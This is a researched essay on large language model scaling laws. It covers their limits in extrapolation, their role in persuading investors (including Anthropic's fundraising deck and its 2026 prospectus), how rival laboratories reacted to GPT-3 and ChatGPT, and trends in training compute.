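Extrapolation is still risky. If every model in an experiment has the same number of training tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, so a fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports how well fits made on compute-optimal models predict the results of models with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Kaplan equation for size and data scored 0.50 on average, and the Chinchilla equation scored 0.78.

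Part of the 2020 equation may still be worth keeping. Chinchilla's formula adds the effects of size and data separately, while the 2020 formula combines them inside one bracket. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. In one set of tests, its law had about a third of Chinchilla's error for larger models and less than half for larger datasets. It did only slightly better than Chinchilla on the most distant predictions.

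Loss may also be the wrong thing to fit. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts at very large scale because only one component of the loss follows the law. That component depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, not on the probability it assigns to that token. Across 32 models, the component fitted a power law better than the whole loss did, but the advantage was small (0.86 against 0.84 on Wikipedia text, on the same scale as above), and for some families of models the whole loss fitted better.

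These laws describe only the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A law that relates loss to parameters and a fixed body of text can't forecast the result, because in this stage the model produces much of its own training material and is trained to score higher rather than to predict existing text.

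Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 10¹³ FLOP to write 100 tokens, and about 100 times as much if it first works through 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats training and answering as parts of one scaling problem, in which longer reasoning competes with a larger model. Because the compute needed for each token rises with the number of parameters, long reasoning gives developers another reason to train smaller models on more text, the opposite of the 2020 paper's advice.

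## How does a scaling law help to persuade investors?

Before training a larger model, a laboratory can use a scaling law to calculate what the training will cost and roughly how far the loss will fall. Two of Anthropic's founders argued in 2022 that this predictability makes investment less risky and speeds up the building of large models, and their critics say much the same. But a scaling law doesn't predict how much customers will pay for the model. Bill Gates came to support Microsoft's investment in OpenAI after seeing a demonstration, and Anthropic can now show investors its sales. Scaling laws probably mattered most when Anthropic was asking for a billion dollars and had hardly any revenue.

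### Anthropic's own argument

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. De-risking an investment means making its return more predictable, so that it is easier to approve even if the average return stays the same. Suppose a manager can spend $10 million on a project with a one-in-ten chance of earning $150 million, or on one that will almost certainly earn $15 million. Both have the same expected return, but most finance committees would prefer the second.

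The argument to investors begins with the cost of training, which a laboratory can calculate from the size of the model and the amount of text. If each V100 chip ran at 30 trillion operations a second, training GPT-3 took about 2.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that cost about $4.4 million, which agrees with the estimate of several million dollars that Ganguli and colleagues cite. Big Technology reports tens of millions, which may also include experiments, staff and failed runs.

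The scaling law then gives the loss. Under the 2020 compute law, ten times GPT-3's compute should lower it by 11%. How much a lower loss improves usefulness is less certain. In their paper's introduction, Ganguli and colleagues write that loss tends to correlate "loosely" with performance on many tasks, and a few pages later that it correlates "well on average". They argue that a company can accept this uncertainty if its revenue depends on average performance across many tasks. A search company can't know beforehand which queries a better model will help with, but it gains if the typical answer improves.

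A scaling law also makes a laboratory less likely to waste a training run. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developers know to look for a bug, perhaps in the data or numerical precision. They can also check whether a new design keeps its advantage as models grow, and focus on scale if it doesn't.

The calculation an investor wants is roughly this:

extra revenue per dollar = (fall in loss per dollar) × (extra revenue per unit of loss)

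A company can calculate the first factor from the 2020 equations and the price of chips. Ganguli and colleagues say that it can calculate its return only if it finds a valuable output that improves smoothly as the loss falls. Readers can easily miss this condition because the paper uses the word "de-risk" several times.

Clark, Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote the paper. Clark constructed the main arguments about why companies build and release large models, and Amodei guided the overall framing. Ganguli, who ran the experiments, was not a founder. Two founders therefore made the critics' causal claim themselves when they wrote that many institutions had already started building large models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", and because the models were useful in products such as search engines. They expected more companies to build ever-larger models over the next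 few years.

Clark and Amodei were well placed to know, but the paper is weak evidence about anyone else's motives. It names no investor or executive who approved a budget because of a scaling law. Its main evidence is a timeline of large models that other organisations announced after GPT-3, and those organisations may have been copying GPT-3 without caring much about the equations. Ganguli and colleagues also list scientific curiosity and prestige as motives, since a large model can help a company to recruit researchers or a country to show off. They say that predictability may help to justify research "within large institutions", which describes a manager approving a project more than an outsider buying shares.

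They also argued that governments should give academics more computing power, as a counterweight to industry. They pointed out that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion.

### A forecast of 800 trillion parameters

To show how scale might translate into economic value, Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as film recommenders, a commercially valuable job that nobody had designed them for. They used a public collection of about a million ratings, from 1 to 5, that some 6,000 people had given to about 4,000 films. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 earlier ratings, and stopped before the rating of a new film. The researchers calculated the model's prediction by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave 4 a probability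 of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the prediction was 4.4.

They measured the root mean square error by squaring the difference between each prediction and the real rating, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

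The error fell smoothly as the models grew, and the largest did slightly better than a method that ignores personal taste. The researchers extrapolated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised system. Even training it on no more text than GPT-3 would cost about $20 billion at the prices assumed above. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 245 million times GPT-3's compute.

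Ganguli and colleagues concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models in this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then. A smooth, predictable trend can therefore be a good reason not to spend. The exact number means little, because it is an extrapolation about 15,000 times beyond the largest model in their series, which had 52 billion parameters. They also point out that fine-tuning a model for the task might have produced a more encouraging result.

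The researchers could not have calculated the 800 trillion figure from the 2020 equations. They had to measure how the error on film ratings changed with model size, and a company would have to make a similar measurement for each product it was considering.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

Film ratings improved smoothly, but accuracy in three-digit addition jumped. Models in the GPT-3 series with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the model with 13 billion reached 8%, and the one with 175 billion reached 80%. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' results would have had no reason to pay for a larger model in the hope that it could add, and even after seeing the 8% they couldn't have known whether the next result would be 20% or 80%.

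Some of the jump may come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts only if all three are right. A model that gets each digit right 43% of the time will get 8% of answers right, and one that gets each digit right 93% of the time will get 80%. Accuracy per digit roughly doubles, while accuracy on whole sums rises tenfold. A researcher might therefore forecast the ability better by tracking single digits, but customers pay for correct sums.

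Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, while the full model scored 60%. Google's models for writing programs solved 6% of a set of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after barely improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The overall loss can still fall smoothly because any single task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. In the researchers' experience, such jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

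Later work has not made particular abilities reliably predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that a simple linear law held in only 39% of the cases they reanalysed, so an investor who backed one particular ability using such a law would have been wrong more often than right. This matters less for a company that sells a general model for thousands of purposes, which was the kind of business Ganguli and colleagues had in mind.

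Larger models can also bring unexpected costs. In another experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They oppose using language models for this and chose the task to show that a harmful ability can appear without anyone intending it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk score designed for this task. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. In a separate test, the models' writing became steadily more toxic as they grew. A company has to weigh the cost of lawsuits, scandals and extra safety work against its revenue, and it can't predict that cost from a loss curve.

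The formula for revenue also leaves out competitors. Once OpenAI had published the equations, any laboratory could calculate the same fall in loss for the same money. If two companies each spend a billion dollars and end up with equally good models, they have to compete on price, and their customers may get most of the benefit. Publishing a scaling law can therefore make profit less certain even while making the technical result more certain.

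### What Microsoft saw before it invested

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling-law equations became public. In Karen Hao's account, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other senior executives already supported an initial investment, and only Bill Gates held out. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 and its robotic hand that had learned to solve a Rubik's cube did not excite him much. He wanted a research assistant that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them.

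GPT-2 fell far short of this, although it could write basic summaries of documents and answer some questions. Some of OpenAI's researchers thought that a larger model, trained on more data and on tasks closer to what Gates wanted, might at least stop him from opposing the deal. In April 2019 a small group flew to Seattle to show him a larger version of GPT-2. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the investment to go ahead.

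Scale played a part in this, since the group relied on a larger model to make a better impression. Several of the future founders were also working out their scaling equations that year, and OpenAI could have shown Microsoft early curves in private. But Gates had asked for particular abilities, and according to Hao, he changed his mind after seeing something that resembled them. A chart of falling loss would not have answered his objection. The demonstration explains only Gates's change of mind, because his colleagues had already decided.

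### A billion dollars before the revenue

By 2023 the scaling-law equations were public, and Anthropic was raising money for its own models. In a fundraising deck from that year, obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic proposed to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It estimated that the model would need about 10²⁵ FLOP and that the company would have to spend $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so investors had to rely on a forecast.

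The request resembles the predictable investment that Ganguli and colleagues had described a year earlier, because it specifies both the compute and the money. Investors could also have estimated the loss. 10²⁵ FLOP is about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The 2020 compute law predicts that this increase would lower the loss by about 16%, while the refitted DeepMind equation, at 20 tokens per parameter, predicts about 5%. Neither equation has a term for capability, so nobody could have derived "ten times as capable" from them, and investors had to trust Anthropic's judgement of how much more capable a lower loss would make the model.

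The compute for one training run would account for only part of the billion dollars. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip at the time, might have sustained 125 trillion operations a second and rented for about $2 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $45 million. The rest of the money would have had to cover experiments, staff, failed runs and serving customers. If so, a scaling law could make only a fairly small part of the budget predictable.

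Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. This argument may have been more persuasive, but it doesn't follow from the scaling laws. Under a power law with diminishing returns, a company that starts late can reach the same loss by buying the same compute, probably at a lower price. A leader needs some other advantage to stay ahead, such as models that help build their successors.

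Investors had also seen ChatGPT by then, and its popularity was evidence of demand, which a scaling law can't provide. The deck alone doesn't show how much weight they gave to each kind of evidence.

### What Anthropic shows investors in 2026

When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, it had much better evidence about revenue. Daily Sabah reports sales of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company spent 251% of its sales on computing power in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. For each dollar it spent on computing, Anthropic therefore had about 40 cents of revenue in the earlier quarter and about $2.08 in the later one.

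The spending in this ratio covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers, so the ratio does not measure the return on training a larger model. Anthropic says improvements in its models have made them faster and cheaper to develop and serve. But the ratio is in dollars, so investors can compare it with another company's. Amodei seems to prefer this measure too. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in December 2025, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

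Anthropic also tells investors how much there might be to earn. It believes that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", as quoted in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). It values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes this as in effect the company's estimate of its market. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, it also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. Neither figure comes from a fitted relation between compute and revenue.

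Another part of the pitch is closer to a scaling argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to make better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If a better model made its successor better or cheaper, the company would have the kind of lasting lead it described in 2023. But this is a much larger claim than Kaplan and colleagues made. Their equations predict the effect of more compute if the training method stays about the same, so they can't predict how much an AI system would improve the method.

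Revenue has turned out to be harder to predict than loss. Anthropic's models may have kept improving on schedule in the third quarter of 2026, but its sales growth slowed to about 45% on the previous quarter, a third of the second quarter's rate. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, and that daily use of OpenAI's rival programming product has risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic warns investors that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate".

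Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) also asked broader questions about the business, including whether Anthropic had a credible plan for buying from several computing suppliers after 2029 and who would control the company. The founders' narrow majority of the votes largely settles the second question. Anthropic also states on the prospectus's cover that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects.

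### Equations, products and sales

The strongest evidence of an effect on investors is for working products. Gates is one example. Hao also reports that a Chinese AI researcher told her in early 2023 that no team in China would have received $1 billion without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. Chinese investors became eager to fund very large models only after ChatGPT, when they had seen enough to expect their money back. The equations had been public for almost three years by then, and evidently had not been enough by themselves to persuade them.

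There was hardly any revenue at the time of the early investments, so it can't explain them. It explains the later ones much better, because an investor can see from $16 billion of sales in six months that customers want the product, even without knowing the scaling law.

The scaling laws could still have made the products more persuasive. A demonstration shows what one model can do, but someone paying for the next model needs a reason to think it will be better. Without the scaling laws, a cautious investor might have taken GPT-3 for the last large gain before progress slowed. This effect would be hard to detect, since an investor who liked the product would probably mention it when asked why they invested. In the clearest documented case of scaling laws being used to win support, GPT-3, the people to convince worked at OpenAI.

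Some of Anthropic's largest investors also had a reason to invest that had little to do with forecasts of a model's loss. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next seven to ten years. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion and stands to receive about $114.5 billion from Anthropic for cloud services. Both companies hold shares that gain value if Anthropic's models succeed, but they also earn money whenever Anthropic buys computing power from them. A supplier can therefore also read the scaling law as a forecast of larger orders, because each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times the compute.

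## How did rival laboratories react?

DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3 appeared, and from the spring of 2021 developers in China, South Korea, Israel and the United States announced models of about the same size. But the leaders of Google, Meta and the big Chinese technology companies made scaling their main strategy only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and mostly in response to it. There is little sign that the scaling-laws paper alone influenced any of them.

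### The models that followed GPT-3

Ganguli and colleagues name all eight of these models in their account of the wave:

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 billion |
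| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| LaMDA | Google (US) | January 2022 | 137 billion |

Seven of the eight models have more parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion, and Jurassic-1 has only 3 billion more, which suggests that developers were trying to exceed GPT-3's parameter count. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is the fullest study of the models that followed GPT-3. Cottier found only two groups that tried to copy GPT-3 itself, and only one of them, at Meta, succeeded. The other developers changed something, such as the language or the size; a plain copy would have given them less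 to publish.

The dates are consistent with these models being a response to GPT-3, but don't prove it. The first of them appeared nearly a year after GPT-3, and Meta later produced its copy of GPT-3 in only 78 days, so a team that started after May 2020 had plenty of time.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute went into training it. PanGu-alpha has more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on too little text, and Cottier leaves it off his list of GPT-3-like models. The list includes only models that use all their parameters on every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Megatron-Turing has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took about 2.7 times the compute. None of the eight models increased compute as much as OpenAI had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when it rose very roughly a hundredfold.

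### DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving led research in OpenAI's safety group before he moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for the "pure language" route to very general AI and for the benefits of larger language models, and that he circulated it shortly after he arrived. DeepMind's staff may therefore have heard the case for scaling from a former colleague of the founders before the January 2020 paper came out.

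Hao writes that GPT-3 then persuaded DeepMind to give this research more resources. Irving's account gives GPT-3 a smaller part. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) quotes him as saying that the people behind Gopher had begun to scale up soon after he joined. They wanted language models for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

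DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, with a little under twice GPT-3's compute. It kept the model secret for a year, partly because of the harm wider access might do. DeepMind therefore had a stronger model than GPT-3 months before most of the models in the table came out, and outsiders who judged its interest in large models by its publications would have badly underestimated it.

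### Google and Meta

Google researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, which Google had invented. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the computing power of its separate projects and train one giant model on text and other kinds of data. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT threatened the company's business.

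Google was still pursuing scale. In January 2020, five days after Kaplan and colleagues posted their paper, it announced Meena, a chatbot. By the estimate Cottier uses, Meena took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third as much as GPT-3. A year later Google published Switch Transformer, which has more than a trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so it needs far less compute than its size suggests. PaLM, announced in April 2022, uses all of its 540 billion parameters for each token and took about eight times GPT-3's compute to train. Google's researchers could evidently get large amounts of computing power, but Dean failed to secure first claim on the division's chips for any one project.

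Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. She said that laboratories like Google could have afforded such a model before OpenAI built one, but she couldn't say whether Google would have made it a priority. In Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), she also says that Google had not released LaMDA mainly because of ethical concerns, and that she thought her managers were genuinely worried about misuse. Some of Google's apparent lack of interest was therefore reluctance to release large models rather than to build them.

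In 2020, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, pressed for similar resources, but the leadership wasn't interested, so the researchers put together what computing power they could. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and expected it to reach its limits quickly. Yet in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with about 2% lower average accuracy across 14 tests.

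Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for the original, and that 11 people did the core work instead of 25. The estimate for GPT-3's cost is very uncertain, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Much of the reduction came from newer chips and from two years of published methods and free software. At that price, Meta's researchers could reproduce GPT-3 without a chief executive who believed in scaling.

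### China

Three of the eight models in the table came from China. Huawei and Baidu each developed one with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-sponsored institute, and the third came from Inspur, a server maker. Hao writes that Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu nevertheless treated large language models as an addition to their research and saw no reason to suspend other projects.

A small budget could explain PanGu-alpha's short training run, but Cottier thinks a deadline or a technical fault could explain it just as well. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern called the samples from PanGu and other Chinese models generally underwhelming. He also worried that Chinese laboratories had begun to hide their best work, which would make their published models weak evidence of how hard they were trying.

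Curiosity about GPT-3 was high. In 2020, searches for it made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, with about a third of China's share, and the United States came seventeenth. China blocks Google, so its figure comes from an unusual and probably rather technical group of users. The South Korean figure is easier to trust, and the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA within a year of the GPT-3 paper.

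### EleutherAI's open version

EleutherAI, the second group that tried to copy GPT-3, was an independent collective with almost no money, and its members mostly worked part-time. It started writing its training code in December 2020. It first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these weren't enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, then a small cloud-computing company, offered graphics processors instead. The company planned to rent chips to people training large models, and wanted EleutherAI to test its hardware and find out what those customers would need.

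In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. CoreWeave had too few chips for a larger model. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the group had the skills to match GPT-3. Cottier thinks that is too high, because the group never faced the problems of a full-sized training run.

EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for the best training settings, so it based them on those in the GPT-3 paper. It also gave away its own work, including a text collection called the Pile. Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

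OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights (its trained parameters) private had helped to provoke this openness, and by 2022 it had also given others a reason to build large models. Meta complained that restricted access was holding back research into the models' faults. So did BigScience, a collaboration that trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with €3 million of sponsored computing.

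### Knowing that it works and knowing how

Rethink Priorities finds that DeepMind and Google knew how to build a model like GPT-3 and had the engineers, text and chips to do it. They lacked only the knowledge that it was worth building, because they had not seen how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with scale. For smaller developers, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers.

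OpenAI supplied most of the evidence that scaling worked, but rival laboratories got much of their practical help from Nvidia. OpenAI did not publish the software it had used to train GPT-3. Nvidia had released its own training software, Megatron-LM, in September 2019, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it. Nvidia had an obvious motive, since the code helps people train language models on Nvidia's chips.

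Cottier estimated how much time each kind of knowledge saved, or would have saved if OpenAI or someone else had published it:

| Knowledge | Who gained or would have gained | Time saved | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| That GPT-3 existed and worked | DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (unpublished) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
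| GPT-3's training code (unpublished) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it (unpublished) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These numbers are uncertain. For the training settings, the summary of the same study gives one month instead of two weeks. The first row is the hardest to check, but it also matters most because DeepMind and Google were the rivals most able to overtake OpenAI.

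To get the six months, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model that took as much compute as GPT-3. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. But some models always use about ten times as much compute as the trend, and allowing for them gave July 2020, only 2 months after it. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory also told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year early. He gave these three answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

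0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the estimate to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. The starting estimate would have been two years if based on the average trend, or two months if based only on the outliers.

Cottier uses the same six-month figure for how long another developer would have taken to discover the scaling laws or develop a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither. That is a different question, so the two estimates don't support each other. He also couldn't tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to the GPT-3 paper, the publicity that followed it or inside information. His work is better informed than most guesses on the subject, because he interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience building large language models. He thanks Jack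 Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, among others, for feedback.

### Two forecasts from 2020

Two writers who took scaling seriously disagreed about what rivals would do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, predicted nearly the opposite in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020). He used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have long had the means to build a transformative AI system but nobody has realised that it is possible. He expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

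Jones based this mostly on budgets. He put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital investment, so any of them could have afforded a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger. One obstacle he saw was the supply of chips. GPT-3 had needed about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a project a hundred times larger would have taken the whole quarter's supply.

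In the comments on the post, Gwern agreed that rivals had the money but thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his view, Google Brain was too focused on products, and DeepMind expected to build intelligence module by module, using the human brain as a guide. Another reader worried that the exchange amounted to a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. The reply was that executives at rival companies would almost certainly wonder why a competitor had something they didn't once OpenAI had opened the API.

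Nine months later, Jones called his own post "shrill". Nobody had announced anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and persuading people with large budgets had proved much harder than he expected. He still saw a substantial chance of a model with ten times GPT-3's compute within 18 months. PaLM came fairly close in April 2022, with about eight times.

The hundredfold increase took much longer. In 2020, Jones had imagined a technology giant spending $1 billion. Anthropic asked investors for that sum in 2023, when it was planning a model with only about 32 times GPT-3's compute. Jones had changed career because of GPT-3, and by 2022 he was at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the paper by Ganguli and colleagues.

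Gwern's forecast held for longer, but parts of it were wrong. By May 2022 he was writing that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scaling, so at least two important laboratories had changed their approach within two years. There was still no arms race among the big companies, and he predicted that they would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he has since added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction.

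### The equations, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The scaling laws were public for four months before the GPT-3 paper, from January 23 to May 28, 2020. A laboratory that already had a model like GPT-2 might have had just enough time to act on them, but no rival announced a model like GPT-3 until a year after OpenAI did. DeepMind, the one laboratory known to have been scaling up in those months, had probably begun before the laws were published. Still, four months is too short to show that the equations had no influence. They did affect how large some developers made their later models, but a company chooses a model's size after it has decided to build one.

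Ganguli and colleagues claim that predictability drove the wave, but the effect of predictability is hard to separate from that of GPT-3, because many readers would have believed the forecast only after seeing it come true.

GPT-3 made little impression at first, and OpenAI seems to have wanted it that way. A senior staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper by months, partly out of concern about the pace of progress towards artificial general intelligence. The team also wrote the paper to avoid hype.

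For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak. They rose sharply after July 11, as people with early access to the API posted examples of the model writing working software, and peaked in the week of July 19. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up the spread of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. If that is right, the API probably did more than either paper to prompt rivals to act. Amodei says he did not control decisions like the one to release it.

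Rival laboratories reacted much more strongly to ChatGPT. Hao writes that Google declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with Google Brain to build the Gemini models. Mark Zuckerberg, who regretted having stayed out, put Meta's full resources into the race, and Chinese companies finally had evidence that customers would pay. Gwern compares the reaction to the alarm in the United States after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

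ChatGPT was a small technical advance. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing OpenAI model with a more convenient web page, and says that nobody inside or outside the company foresaw how popular it would be. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI almost two years earlier, so they were not responsible for the decision to release it. But their work contributed to the product that finally alarmed Google, because OpenAI had developed ChatGPT from GPT-3 using a method of training on human preferences that Dario Amodei and Brown had helped to invent.

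## Would computing power have grown as fast without them?

The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2018, with no clear acceleration around January 2020. The founders' work could still have sped up the field, since a six-month advance would be too small to see in the data. Estimates of the time they saved range from a few months to several years, partly because they imagine history without different things: the equations, GPT-3, the decision to publish, or OpenAI itself.

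### How researchers measure the growth

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because other papers had cited it more than 1,000 times or because a well-known product used it. New papers have had little time to collect citations, so from 2020 onwards the researchers relied more on their own judgement. Unfortunately, their selection method therefore changes at the date that matters here.

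If a paper didn't state its training compute, they estimated it from the network's design, or from the chips and the training time. They counted only the final training run and expected most estimates to be within a factor of about two of the true figure.

Sevilla and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. Up to 2010, compute doubled every 21 months (about 1.5-fold growth a year). After that, compute for most systems doubled every 5.7 months (4.3-fold a year). A group of 16 unusually large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, grew only about 2.3-fold a year. They first chose this group by eye and set a statistical threshold afterwards, and they say the data can be interpreted in other ways.

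### Before and after 2020

Epoch AI, a research organisation that continues this work, repeated the analysis in May 2024 with 333 estimates from 2010 onwards. It now counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Whether growth sped up depends on which models are counted. For all notable models, compute grew 3.2-fold a year up to June 2020 and 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024. But the second figure has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8, and a bent trend line didn't reliably fit the whole period better than a straight one. For frontier models, growth slowed from 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020 to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI dates that slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019, before the scaling-laws paper.

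Its tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly on existing machines. For experiments beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, growth after 2018 depended more on decisions to buy hardware, and an argument or a demonstration could have had more influence.

The computing power used to train language models started from a low base and grew much faster, about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. For the ten largest models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around June 2020, close to GPT-3's release, because they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, which until then had included game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaStar. So GPT-3 may have changed what the largest clusters were used for more than how fast they grew.

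The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the five largest language models. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six for this trend. The landmarks below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the last column is the average growth that each implies when measured from GPT-3:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth since GPT-3 |
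|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.1-fold |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1-fold |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5-fold |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2-fold |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.4-fold |
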